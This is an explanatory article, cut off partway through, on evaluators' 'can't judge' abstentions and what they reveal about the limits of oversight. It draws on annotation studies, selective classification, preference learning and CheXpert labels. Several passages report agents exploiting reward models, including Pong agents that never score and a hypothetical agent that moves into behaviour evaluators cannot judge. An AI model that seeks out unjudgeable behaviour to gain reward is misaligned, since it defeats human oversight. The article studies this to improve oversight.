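# "Can't judge" responses from human and AI evaluators, and what they show about the limits of oversight

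## What a "can't judge" response is and how it can be analysed

Developers of AI systems rely on evaluators, who may be people or other AI systems, to judge what a model produces, such as whether an answer is correct or which of two summaries is better. They use these verdicts to score benchmarks and to train later models. Many rating forms let the evaluator decline to give a verdict by choosing "can't judge", "unsure", "N/A" or "skip", and such a response is usually called an abstention. Abstentions interest people who study the oversight of AI because they might show where an evaluator's judgement stops being reliable. Whether they do has to be tested, since evaluators also abstain for unrelated reasons and can give wrong verdicts with full confidence.

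In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked AI systems' answers to German medical examination questions as "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". They saw each question with answers from five language models and a reference answer for guidance. Suppose a neurologist is marking an answer about a rare metabolic disease of childhood. The answer uses a different term from the reference, and the neurologist can't tell whether both terms describe the same defect. The study's guidelines call for "abstain" here, which means that the rater lacks the specific expertise to judge the answer confidently. If the answer were too vague for anyone to establish its correctness, the guidelines would require "incorrect" instead. Both situations feel like "I can't tell" to the rater, so readers need to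 know the guidelines to interpret the data.

### One button, several meanings

The neurologist abstains for lack of skill. The item has a correct verdict, the evidence for it is on the screen, and a paediatrician could probably reach that verdict. This reason for abstaining bears most directly on the limits of oversight.

Evidence can also be missing altogether. If a video never shows the inside of a drawer, a more skilled annotator will be no better able to say what is in it. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) presents a benchmark for robots that answer questions about their surroundings. Fifty non-experts wrote questions about five first-person video clips, and two trained annotators tried to answer each question from the footage. If both concluded that the footage supported no reliable answer, the question was labelled as one that calls for abstention. If their answers conflicted,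 a senior expert decided whether the footage lacked the information or an annotator had made a mistake.

Sometimes an evaluator can't judge an item because the question is flawed. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams, and proposed five sources of annotation problems. Two of them are easy to confuse. "Impossibility" means that the data contain too little information to settle the verdict, and the remedy is to reprocess the data or drop the item. "Ambiguity" means that the instructions contain too little information, and the remedy is to rewrite them.

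A question may also not apply. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared AI judges with human ratings on several benchmarks. For graded criteria, they gave most of their judges an option labelled "Cannot assess / not applicable", which combines two meanings. Suppose a criterion asks how well a chatbot recovered from its errors. A rater who answers "N/A" may mean only that the chatbot made none, and if many raters use the option that way, the remaining ratings will come disproportionately from conversations in which it did make errors.

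Other items have several reasonable verdicts. When the annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic reasoning in online comments, reviewed their disagreements, they often accepted a colleague's different label as equally correct. They had originally chosen identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the variable. After compatible answers and corrected errors were included, the figure was at least 72% for every variable. An evaluator who sees two valid readings but can record only one might well choose "can't judge", and this wouldn't indicate weak judgement.

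A tie differs from a "can't judge" response because the evaluator has compared the two replies and judged them equally good. If the form has no "equal" option, though, evaluators are likely to record ties as "can't judge", where they look like ignorance.

Finally, the evaluator may answer "can't judge" to save effort, since checking a long argument can take an hour and skipping it takes a second. Harvey and colleagues' scheme would class this as "error", a failure to follow instructions, for which they suggest retraining, feedback or removing the annotator. When people answer "can't judge" for one of the other reasons, those remedies punish them for answering honestly. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although that much disagreement was more likely a sign of ambiguous or impossible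 items.

Offering evaluators a separate button for each reason seems much easier than working out the reason afterwards. *EARS* (2026) concerns systems in which AI agents decline requests and developers want to know why. People sorted 602 abstentions into four categories, and GPT-5 then tried to reproduce their labels. It matched them much more often when the reason concerned the agent (87.6% for a missing capability and 86.8% for a request sent to the wrong agent) than when it concerned the item (58.3% for insufficient input and 45.5% for an ambiguous query). Researchers don't always try to separate the two item-related reasons. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of cancer patients' files, uses a single category of disagreement for both records with too little information and questions with more than one defensible reading.

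### When to abstain: Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machine recognition of printed characters, gave the standard rule for how unsure an honest evaluator should be before abstaining on a sound question. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) sets out the rule in modern form. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong verdict, 0 for a right verdict and *c* for an abstention. If the evaluator thinks the best available verdict has probability *p* of being right, its expected penalty is 1 − *p* for giving that verdict and *c* for abstaining. Giving the verdict is better when 1 − *p* is less than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. When *p* equals 1 − *c*, the two choices have the same expected penalty.

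With *c* = 0.2, the evaluator should answer only at a confidence of at least 80%. Whether the confidence is 88% or 96% makes no difference to the decision. Charoenphakdee and colleagues keep *c* below 0.5, so that abstaining is always better than giving a verdict with less than an even chance of being right. (With only two possible verdicts, a higher *c* would make abstention pointless, because the likelier of the two always has a probability of at least one half.)

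In practice, nobody may know *c*. For example, it may be unclear how bad an "unsure" from a physician is compared with a wrong verdict. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, considered two formulations that don't require *c*. The organiser can fix the highest acceptable error rate among the verdicts and ask for as many verdicts as possible, or fix the share of items that must receive a verdict and ask for as few errors as possible. They proved that both formulations, like Chow's, lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to work out the chance of error on each item, answer if it is below some threshold and abstain if it is above.

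Most human evaluators aren't given a penalty, target or threshold to guide when they abstain, so each sets their own threshold. This probably explains part of the spread in abstention rates among the physicians studied by Philipp and colleagues. On the hardest questions, the median physician abstained on 13.74% of answers, but the middle half of the panel ranged from 7.48% to 41.33%. Differences in expertise must also explain some of the spread, and we can't separate the two effects using abstention rates alone.

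### Coverage, selective risk and recall

Any evaluator who may abstain can be described by coverage, the share of items that receive a verdict, and selective risk, the error rate among those verdicts. An evaluator can usually lower selective risk by abstaining more, which reduces coverage. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, drew such curves for image classifiers. One of their networks got about 6.5% of small photographs wrong when it had to label all of them. The error rate fell to 4.9% when it labelled only the 96% on which it was most confident, to 1.5% at 85% coverage, and to 0.9% at 79%. Their method also provides a statistical guarantee for the chosen confidence threshold.

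An invented example shows what these two numbers leave out. An evaluator is given 1,000 items and would get 200 wrong under forced choice (with no way to abstain). Given an "unsure" button, the evaluator uses it on 150 items, 90 of which they would otherwise have got wrong.

| | Right if forced to answer | Wrong if forced to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a verdict | 740 | 110 | 850 |
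| Abstains | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 850 out of 1,000, or 85%. Selective risk is 110 out of 850, or 12.9%. The third quantity, abstention recall, is the share of the evaluator's potential errors that it avoids by abstaining. If forced to answer every item, the evaluator would get 200 wrong. It abstains on 90 of these, so its abstention recall is 45%. The other 110 are silent errors, which are wrong verdicts given without any sign of doubt.

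*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) recommends dividing the silent errors by all the items, including those the evaluator passed over. This "generalized risk" is 110 out of 1,000, or 11%. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular verdict needs the selective risk, while someone running the whole process needs the generalized risk, which is how often an item that enters the process will come out silently wrong.

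The invented evaluator's recall of 45% is halfway between what random and perfect abstention would achieve at the same coverage. If it had abstained on 150 items chosen at random, about 30 of them would have been would-be errors, giving a recall of 15% and leaving selective risk at 20%, the same as without the button. If every abstention had fallen on a would-be error, recall would have been 75% and selective risk 50 out of 850, or 5.9%. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a general ceiling that matches this 5.9%. Once coverage exceeds the evaluator's accuracy on all items, the best possible accuracy on the answered items is overall accuracy divided by coverage, here 0.80/0.85, or 94.1%.

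The "can't judge" option is still worth having. With Chow's penalty of 0.2 per abstention, the total loss is 200 under forced choice and 110 + 30 = 140 when evaluators can abstain. But an abstention policy can reduce the total loss and still miss most of the errors.

### Confidence that is calibrated and confidence that ranks

Many evaluators, especially AI judges, give a confidence score with each verdict, and someone else decides which scores are too low to accept. These scores can be good in two separate ways.

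An evaluator is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are right. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, point out that a predictor that always states the average rate is calibrated but not accurate about any single case. The evaluator in the example could say "80%" on all 1,000 items and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use those scores to find the 200 errors.

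Confidence scores can separate wrong verdicts from right ones only if they rank the right ones higher. The usual measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An evaluator who reports 99% confidence in every right verdict and 95% in every wrong one is badly overconfident but ranks perfectly, so discarding verdicts below 97% would remove every error. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration and ranking in 80 language models on a hard multiple-choice test and found that good calibration did not necessarily bring good ranking.

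This limits the benefit of recalibration, which adjusts the scores after the fact, for instance by reading every "95%" as "70%". Rabanser and Papernot show that an adjustment which preserves the order of the scores leaves the accepted items, and therefore the selective risk, unchanged at any given coverage. In their experiments on image classifiers, the most common adjustment, temperature scaling (which can reorder items slightly), clearly improved calibration but barely moved the classifiers towards the ceiling. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the items, helped most. Calibration still matters for anyone who applies Chow's rule literally, because a fixed cut-off at 80% only makes sense if answers scored at 80% are right about 80% of the time.

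Ranking also gets worse on unfamiliar material. When Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on corrupted images, or on tissue slides from a hospital system not in the training data, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below the ceiling. The classifiers were more often confidently wrong, and abstention no longer isolated the easy cases. This is worrying for oversight because an evaluator most needs to notice its limits on kinds of item it has not seen before.

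### When missing verdicts can be ignored

The most common way to handle abstentions is to delete them and analyse the remaining responses. Statisticians have a long-standing classification for deciding when this is safe. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) applies it to medical tests that give no clear result.

Verdicts are "missing completely at random" if the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the item or the evaluator, as when a server drops one rating in fifty. Deleting these loses some precision but introduces no bias. Verdicts are "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on things the researcher has recorded. If a neurologist skips many paediatric questions, but the ones skipped are no harder than the ones answered, the researcher can compare verdicts within each specialty or give the remaining paediatric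 verdicts extra weight, and the gaps will introduce no bias. Verdicts are "missing not at random" if the chance of a gap depends on the missing verdict itself, even among items with the same recorded features. An evaluator who abstains because an item is hard, and who would probably have got it wrong, produces gaps of this kind unless the records capture the difficulty.

In the invented example, deleting the abstentions makes an evaluator who is right 80% of the time appear to be right 87.1% of the time. If a faulty server had caused the 150 gaps instead, the apparent accuracy would have stayed at about 80%.

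Inconclusive results from medical tests are a close parallel to "can't judge" responses. Stahlmann and colleagues distinguish uninterpretable results, such as a blurred scan, from intermediate ones, which fall between clearly positive and clearly negative. If a blurred scan is a technical accident, the clinic can often repeat it. Patients with intermediate results may be moving from health to disease, and a study that excludes them tests only the clear cases and can overstate the test's accuracy. Yet 40% of studies of CT coronary angiography, a heart scan, excluded missing or inconclusive results.

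The physicians' abstentions in the German study look like the dangerous kind. Philipp and colleagues had the physicians rate each question's difficulty, and the median abstention rate rose at every step, from 2.68% on the easiest questions to 13.74% on the hardest. The reference verdict for each answer was the majority verdict of the physicians who did not abstain. Most questions had only two primary raters, so, taken literally, this rule makes one physician's verdict the consensus whenever the other abstains, which will happen most often on hard questions. Adjusting for the recorded difficulty would help only a little, because the physicians agreed poorly on which questions were difficult (0.208 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The myeloma researchers took more care when only one annotator abstained, and a senior haematologist checked the other annotator's answer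 before accepting it. But when both abstained, the researchers dropped the item without review, and those items are presumably among the hardest in the set.

When a study deletes "can't judge" responses, reporting how many it deleted is a useful minimum. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a test of AI judges that rate responses involving images, let the judges answer "N/A" to items that were unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess. It excludes those items from its scores and reports the abstention rate separately. Certain judges abstained more than half the time on some types of manipulated item, which suggests that they detected a problem. They remained just as unreliable on the manipulated items they did score.

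Stahlmann and colleagues stress that a researcher cannot tell which kind of gap a dataset contains by analysing the remaining verdicts. The researcher has to know something about why each evaluator abstained, or find out what verdict the evaluator would have given.

### Do the abstentions mark the limit?

The limit of reliable oversight is the point, for a given evaluator and kind of item, beyond which accuracy falls below the level the use requires. Abstentions mark that limit only if abstention recall is high and selective risk is low, and either can be true without the other. An expert who would get 20 items in 1,000 wrong and abstains on just one of those has a selective risk of about 2% and a recall of 5%. The expert's verdicts are safe enough for most purposes, but the abstentions are useless for finding where the expert fails. A novice who would get 600 wrong and abstains on 500 of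 those has a recall of 83%, yet a fifth of the remaining verdicts are wrong. Coverage should be reported with both numbers, because an evaluator who abstains on everything has a recall of 100%. The evaluator in the main example, with a recall of 45% and a selective risk of 12.9%, fails the test for any use that needs an error rate below about one in ten.

Abstention rates alone can't be used to measure recall. Philipp and colleagues also gave their questions to nine AI judges, and the two that agreed most with the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. Since they made errors by the physicians' standard, their recall was zero. The two judges that abstained most, on 6.41% and 4.23% of answers, were small models that agreed least with the physicians, and their abstentions had little relation to how difficult the physicians found the questions. One of them abstained slightly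 more often on the easiest questions than on the hardest.

Measuring recall requires gold items, whose correct verdicts are already known, and a forced guess after each abstention. Ordinary rating projects lack both. With gold items alone, a researcher studying the invented evaluator would find the 110 silent errors among the 850 verdicts, but would not know how many of the 150 abstentions would have been errors. Recall could be anywhere from zero, if the evaluator would have judged all 150 correctly, to 58% (150 out of 260), if all 150 would have been wrong. The forced guesses are needed to narrow that range to a single figure. However, an evaluator who has just said "unsure" may put less effort into the guess than into an ordinary verdict, which would inflate the count of would-be errors and therefore recall. Survey researchers have run similar experiments on people who answer "don't know".

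Gold items have known verdicts because somebody was able to judge them, so they tend to be easier to judge. A recall of 90% on gold items is good evidence about similar items, but much weaker evidence about items that no available evaluator can check.

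## Robot video clips: "unable to compare" answers in preference training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) discarded "can't judge" answers when training AI agents on human comparisons. The agents learned to control simulated robots and play Atari games without being given the true score. Instead, people (mostly contractors) watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the clip in which better things happened. The average answer took three to five seconds, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true score. Developers of language models later adopted the approach, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

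The contractors could prefer either clip, call a "tie" or answer "can't tell". Under the instructions, "tie" was for clips that looked about the same, and "can't tell" was for clips that a contractor didn't understand or found hard to evaluate. In one task the agent had to keep a pendulum pointing up, and the instructions told contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen in both clips and many "can't tells" where it was off the side of the screen. The Atari instructions also told contractors to keep "can't tell" answers to a minimum unless they were truly confused, which may have led some to guess instead of abstaining. The paper doesn't report how often contractors chose "can't tell".

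### Ties pull on the reward model and dropped pairs don't

The agent never learns from the comparisons directly. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict them, and the agent learns to maximise the reward that this network predicts. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the predicted rewards summed over each clip, and let *d* = *R*₁ − *R*₂ be the gap between them. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952 for scoring items from paired comparisons, turns the gap into the probability that a person prefers clip 1:

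P(1 over 2) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting the chance that one beats the other.

Each stored comparison has two weights, μ₁ and μ₂, which add up to 1. A preference for clip 1 gives weights of 1 and 0, and a tie gives ½ and ½. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of this loss over all stored comparisons:

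loss = −μ₁ ln P(1 over 2) − μ₂ ln P(2 over 1)

When a contractor answered "can't tell", Christiano and colleagues left the pair out of the database, so the pair adds nothing to the sum. Suppose the reward model currently predicts a gap of 2 in favour of clip 1, which means a 0.88 probability that clip 1 is preferred. The table shows the effect of each possible answer. The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals the predicted probability minus μ₁. Training shrinks the gap when the slope is positive and widens it when the slope is negative.

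| Contractor's answer | Stored weights | Loss at a gap of 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | 1, 0 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Clip 2 is better | 0, 1 | 2.13 | +0.88 |
| Tie | ½, ½ | 1.13 | +0.38 |
| Can't tell | none | none | none |

The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero, so ties push the network towards giving both clips the same reward. Christiano and colleagues note that ties are quite informative if they aren't too common. A "can't tell" pair leaves the gap at whatever the other comparisons imply.

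To allow for unreliable answers, the actual training assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted probability in this example to 0.84 and the tie loss to about 1.01. But the 10% applies equally to every pair, so the reward model cannot represent that people find some clips much harder to judge than others.

### The agent still goes where people couldn't judge

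The reward model assigns a reward to every clip, including those in dropped pairs. It extrapolates the reward for an off-screen pendulum from clips in which people could see the pendulum. The result may be fine, but if that reward is too high, the agent can get more predicted reward by leaving the screen than by balancing the pendulum, and training will push it to do so.

Christiano and colleagues saw an agent exploit a reward model that captured only part of the task. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long volleys. To prevent this, they kept collecting comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed. That only works if people can answer the new questions. Once people can't judge most of what an agent does, new questions will mostly produce more "can't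 tell" answers, which the training software also drops.

The pendulum instructions partly solved this problem by telling contractors that a visible pendulum that hasn't fallen is better than one they can't see. Comparisons between an upright pendulum and an invisible one therefore entered the database and lowered the predicted reward for leaving the screen relative to the reward for success. So dropping pairs is probably most harmful when nearly every clip is hard to judge and no such rule exists. The Atari game Q*bert may be an example. Agents trained on human comparisons failed to beat its first level, and the researchers suggest that short clips of the game can be confusing and difficult to evaluate. However, they didn't isolate the effect of the dropped pairs, and the confusion could equally have harmed training by causing wrong answers.

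The method of choosing questions can lead to more "unable to compare" answers. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. If people can't answer, the models keep disagreeing, and the software may pick similar pairs again. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated teacher that skips any pair of robot clips whose true rewards are too close. On a hammering task, the teacher could answer 13% of the questions chosen for disagreement, compared with 50% of those from a basic reward-learning method.

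Mu and colleagues report that skipping pairs degrades ordinary reward models, but their main comparison doesn't establish this. On a drawer-opening task, agents trained with the basic method succeeded 50% of the time, while agents trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. That difference combines the effect of skipping with the effect of learning from comparisons at all. The researchers got better evidence by making the teacher skip more pairs. Success fell from 50% to 46% on the drawer task and rose from 14% to 17% on a dial-turning task. Both changes are well within the variation between runs.

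### Skips fall on hard pairs but miss many errors

Dropping a pair might still be better than using the label a person would have given if forced to choose. In the human experiments in *S-EPOA* (2024), people had to pick one robot clip from each pair, and their choices matched the true reward less often as the two clips' rewards got closer. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) describes a robot-training experiment with a "skip" option, which the researchers added so that people wouldn't have to give noisy answers to difficult questions. People still made mistakes on the questions they answered.

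Simulations also suggest that missing labels do less harm than wrong ones. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated teachers with various human-like flaws. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, agents did better when the teacher skipped some pairs or called them ties than when it gave a perfect preference for every pair. Agents often did poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers, even at a rate of 10%. However, the teacher that skipped pairs did so when both clips earned too little reward, which a simulated teacher can measure exactly. The result is therefore evidence about pairs of bad clips, but only weak evidence about pairs that nobody understands. Researchers still use this kind of teacher. The one in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) discards pairs in which neither clip is good enough and labels nearly equal pairs 0.5.

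The most useful evidence on abstention comes from the human experiments by Mu and colleagues. People answered more often and more accurately as the difference in true reward between two clips grew, so they did skip mainly hard pairs. In a separate test with clips of a simulated walking figure, people answered 53% of the pairs that the software chose for disagreement, and their answers agreed with the true reward only 67% of the time. Coverage was therefore 53% and selective risk was 33%. Random guessing would have given a selective risk of 50%, so even after people had skipped nearly half the pairs, their remaining answers were not much better than chance.

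Some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements, because the true reward is a formula that the labellers never saw. But labellers did much better on the same task when Mu and colleagues' own method chose the pairs, answering 63% of them with 87% accuracy. This suggests that many of the mistakes in the first condition happened because the pairs were difficult. The researchers didn't ask labellers to guess after each skip, so we can't calculate abstention recall.

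### Alternatives to dropping the pair

Mu and colleagues instead used the skipped pairs to choose better questions. They gave skipped pairs a separate label and trained a network to represent clips as points, placing clips people could tell apart far from each other and clips in skipped pairs close together. The software then favoured questions about clips that were far apart. With real labellers on the walking task, the agent's average score was 421, compared with 266 when pairs were chosen for disagreement. The skipped pairs seem to account for a fairly small part of the method's benefit. When the researchers removed the training step that uses them, success fell from 78% to 71% on the dial task and from 68% to 62% on a sweeping task, drops similar in size to the variation between runs.

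This method treats a skip as a sign that two clips are alike. That is sensible if people skip because the clips are nearly identical, but if the pendulum is off-screen in both clips, it may be doing completely different things in each. The method also steers questions away from behaviour that people find hard to judge, though the agent can still engage in it. This makes better use of the labellers' time but gives the reward model no information about how good that behaviour is.

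Another alternative gives ties their own probability. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested two such models from the 1960s and 1970s. In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge declares a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α. The probability that clip 1 wins becomes 1 / (1 + exp(α − *d*)), the probability that clip 2 wins becomes 1 / (1 + exp(α + *d*)), and a tie gets the remainder. Chen and colleagues set α to about 1.1, so that equally good items tie half the time. At a gap of 2, the model then predicts a win for the better item with probability 0.71, a tie with probability 0.25 and a loss with probability 0.04. If a judge reports a tie at that gap, the slope of the loss is 0.67, which pulls the gap towards zero more strongly than the 0.38 from a 50/50 label. The Davidson model makes the probability of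 a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, and gives a weaker pull of 0.23.

Chen and colleagues tested the two tie models on translation and summarisation with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Adding closely matched pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better text labelled as the winner, made the trained language models worse. Adding the same pairs as ties, with either tie model, did not. The main lesson is that developers shouldn't record near-ties as wins. The experiments don't show how useful human ties are, because Chen and colleagues used automatic scores to decide which pairs counted as tied.

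Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue that explicit tie models are unnecessary because a reward model only has to capture which replies people tend to prefer, not predict how often people will call a tie. They keep the Bradley-Terry formula and give each tie a label of 0.5, as in the 2017 study. To test this, they trained two small language models as reward models on a fixed number of examples and varied the share of ties.

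| Share of ties | Llama, similar data | Llama, different benchmark | Gemma, similar data | Gemma, different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Including some ties in training helped slightly on data similar to the training set, but results on a different benchmark were mixed. Training on ties alone failed, as one would expect, because a reward model can fit them perfectly by giving every reply the same reward. A larger reward model generated all the labels, so this experiment doesn't involve human ties either. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which examines how ignoring ties biases estimates of preference strength, calls for human-labelled datasets that include ties.

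None of these tie models suits "can't tell" answers, because they all make a non-preference most likely when the reward gap is small. People can't compare two off-screen pendulums however large the gap is. A natural extension would be for the network to estimate separately the probability *a* that a person will abstain on a given pair, and to apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the remaining 1 − *a*. An abstention would then have a loss of −ln *a*, which trains the abstention estimate without directly moving the reward gap. Mu and colleagues come close to this when they estimate which pairs people will find ambiguous, but they use the estimate only to choose questions, and predicting abstention as part of reward learning remains a proposal.

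Even a perfect estimate of *a* wouldn't stop the agent from seeking out unjudgeable behaviour. To prevent this, the developer could subtract a penalty from the reward wherever abstention is likely. Suppose off-screen behaviour has a predicted reward of 5 and an 80% chance of abstention, while visible behaviour has a predicted reward of 3 and a 10% chance. With a penalty of 4 times the chance of abstention, off-screen behaviour scores 1.8 and visible behaviour scores 2.6, so the agent would stay on screen. None of the studies above tested such a penalty, although the 2017 rule that a visible upright pendulum ranks above an invisible one has a similar effect.

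The penalty could backfire if abstentions have mixed causes. When an agent has nearly mastered a task, its clips will look almost identical, and people who lack a "tie" button may skip the comparison. The penalty would then push the agent away from its best behaviour. It is also hard to apply the penalty fairly, because people abstain on pairs but the penalty has to apply to single clips, and a person may have understood one of the two.

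### What current preference datasets record

Public datasets of preferences between language-model replies rarely distinguish ties from abstentions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest, an NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people compared each pair of replies. They could choose from six grades, running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or answer "Neither response is valid". They had no option for a tie or for "can't judge", so an annotator without a preference still had to favor one reply.

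Wang and colleagues removed a pair if any annotator answered "neither". For the other pairs, they kept the three scores that agreed best, discarded the pair if those three still differed widely, and rounded the average. Some averages round to zero, for example when two annotators find the second reply slightly better and one finds the first slightly better. The published data include these pairs as ties, but the researchers left them out when training their reward models. A "tie" here means that annotators mildly disagreed, perhaps because both verdicts were reasonable, not that anyone thought the replies were equally good.

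The reported agreement between annotators is 0.89 out of 1. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to strict recruitment and partly to the filtering, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on all the pairs people saw. The share of hedged answers also varied with the company that supplied the annotators. Scores in the multilingual part of the dataset cluster around zero, while scores in the other parts, which a different company handled, cluster around a clear preference for one reply. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier.

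According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four strengths of preference for its Llama 3 models but trained only on the two strongest, which it treated as equivalent. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes both five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales without one. Arena, a popular website where users compare chatbots, offers a "tie" button. Lambert points out that a model can learn from a pair in which both replies are wrong, because one may be less wrong than the other. Removing every pair with a "neither" vote loses that information. How companies handle abstentions internally is mostly unknown. Lambert says that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

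### Merging "both bad" with "cannot judge"

A recent annotation scheme combines the two answers that the pendulum instructions kept separate. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) used it in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* to check whether their automatic scoring of language models agreed with human judgement. Annotators saw a question, the reference answer and two anonymous replies. They could choose either reply, "Tie", or "Both bad / cannot judge", which covered wrong replies, malformed replies and items that they couldn't judge reliably. Annotators labelled 36.5% of the 1,500 pairs "Tie" and 8.3% "Both bad / cannot judge". The analysis counts both labels as half a win for each model.

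Giving each reply half a win is fair for "both bad", which is a kind of tie, but for "cannot judge" it records a tie that nobody observed. Merging the two answers also prevents readers from calculating coverage, which could be anywhere from about 92% to 100%. It affects the main result too, a 94.9% agreement between the annotators and the automatic scorer. If an annotator can't judge a pair and the scorer rates the two replies as equal, the pair counts as agreement, so an abstention can count as evidence that the scorer is accurate.

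The damage is probably small in this case. Annotators had the reference answer, and they used the merged label most often (14.4% of pairs) when the models had received a misleading hint, which is when wrong answers are most likely. Most of these labels therefore probably meant "both bad". The same scheme would be riskier for training a reward model, especially without reference answers. A pair of clips showing fallen pendulums and a pair in which the pendulums can't be seen would both get a 50/50 label. The reward model would learn to give the unseen pair equal rewards, even though one of those pendulums may be upright. It also wouldn't learn that the fallen pair are bad, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' rewards, which is zero whether the clips are equally bad or equally good.

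## Chest X-rays: five ways to train on an "uncertain" label

Preference-training software usually drops the pairs that people can't compare. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar et al., 2019) kept its uncertain labels and compared five ways of training on them. Its public dataset, also called CheXpert, contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. The labels are positive, negative or uncertain for each of 14 findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, and image classifiers learn from them to estimate the probability of each finding. The classifiers are long outdated, but the comparison is still useful because it varied only the treatment of uncertain labels.

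### From a doctor's hedge to a training label

The radiologists wrote free-text reports for the doctors treating the patients. Years later, software turned the reports into labels, so the radiologists never chose "uncertain" from a list of options. A radiologist who wrote "possible small right pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) was helping the treating doctor decide whether to order another scan, and had no reason to consider what a neural network should learn from the phrase.

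The software searched each report's summary for mentions of the 14 findings and applied hand-written rules to each mention. It checked some rules for doubt before the rules for negation, because otherwise the word "exclude" in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would have produced a negative label. It labeled a finding positive if any mention was positive, and uncertain if no mention was positive but at least one was doubtful. The published negative counts include findings that the summary never mentioned.

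The software also labelled "heart size is stable" as uncertain because a stable heart may be normal or enlarged, although the radiologist presumably knew which. To check the labels, two radiologists read 1,000 reports. Irvin and colleagues scored the software's detection of doubt with F1, which combines the share of its "uncertain" labels that were correct with the share of truly uncertain findings that it caught (1 is perfect). The score was 0.94 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), 0.73 for an enlarged heart and only 0.29 for lung opacity. The software also missed doubt that radiologists had expressed. *CheXbert* (2020) describes a report in which the radiologist warned that atelectasis might be hard to distinguish from pneumonia, but which the CheXpert software labelled positive for atelectasis.

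Uncertain labels were common for some findings. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, 12.8% of labels were uncertain and only 6.8% were positive. For an enlarged heart, 3.5% were uncertain and 12.3% were positive.

### The five treatments

Let *p* be the network's estimated probability that a finding is present, and let *y* be the label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. For a definite label, training reduces this loss:

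loss = −*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)

Suppose the network currently estimates *p* = 0.7 for atelectasis on an image with an uncertain label.

The first way is to ignore the uncertain label. An image labeled uncertain for atelectasis adds nothing to the loss for that finding but still counts toward the loss for its other findings. Irvin and colleagues note that this can bias the network unless the labels are missing completely at random. For consolidation, it would also discard more labels than there are positives.

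The second treatment counts the label as negative (*y* = 0). The loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20, and training pushes the estimate towards zero. The third counts it as positive (*y* = 1). The loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36, and training pushes the estimate towards one.

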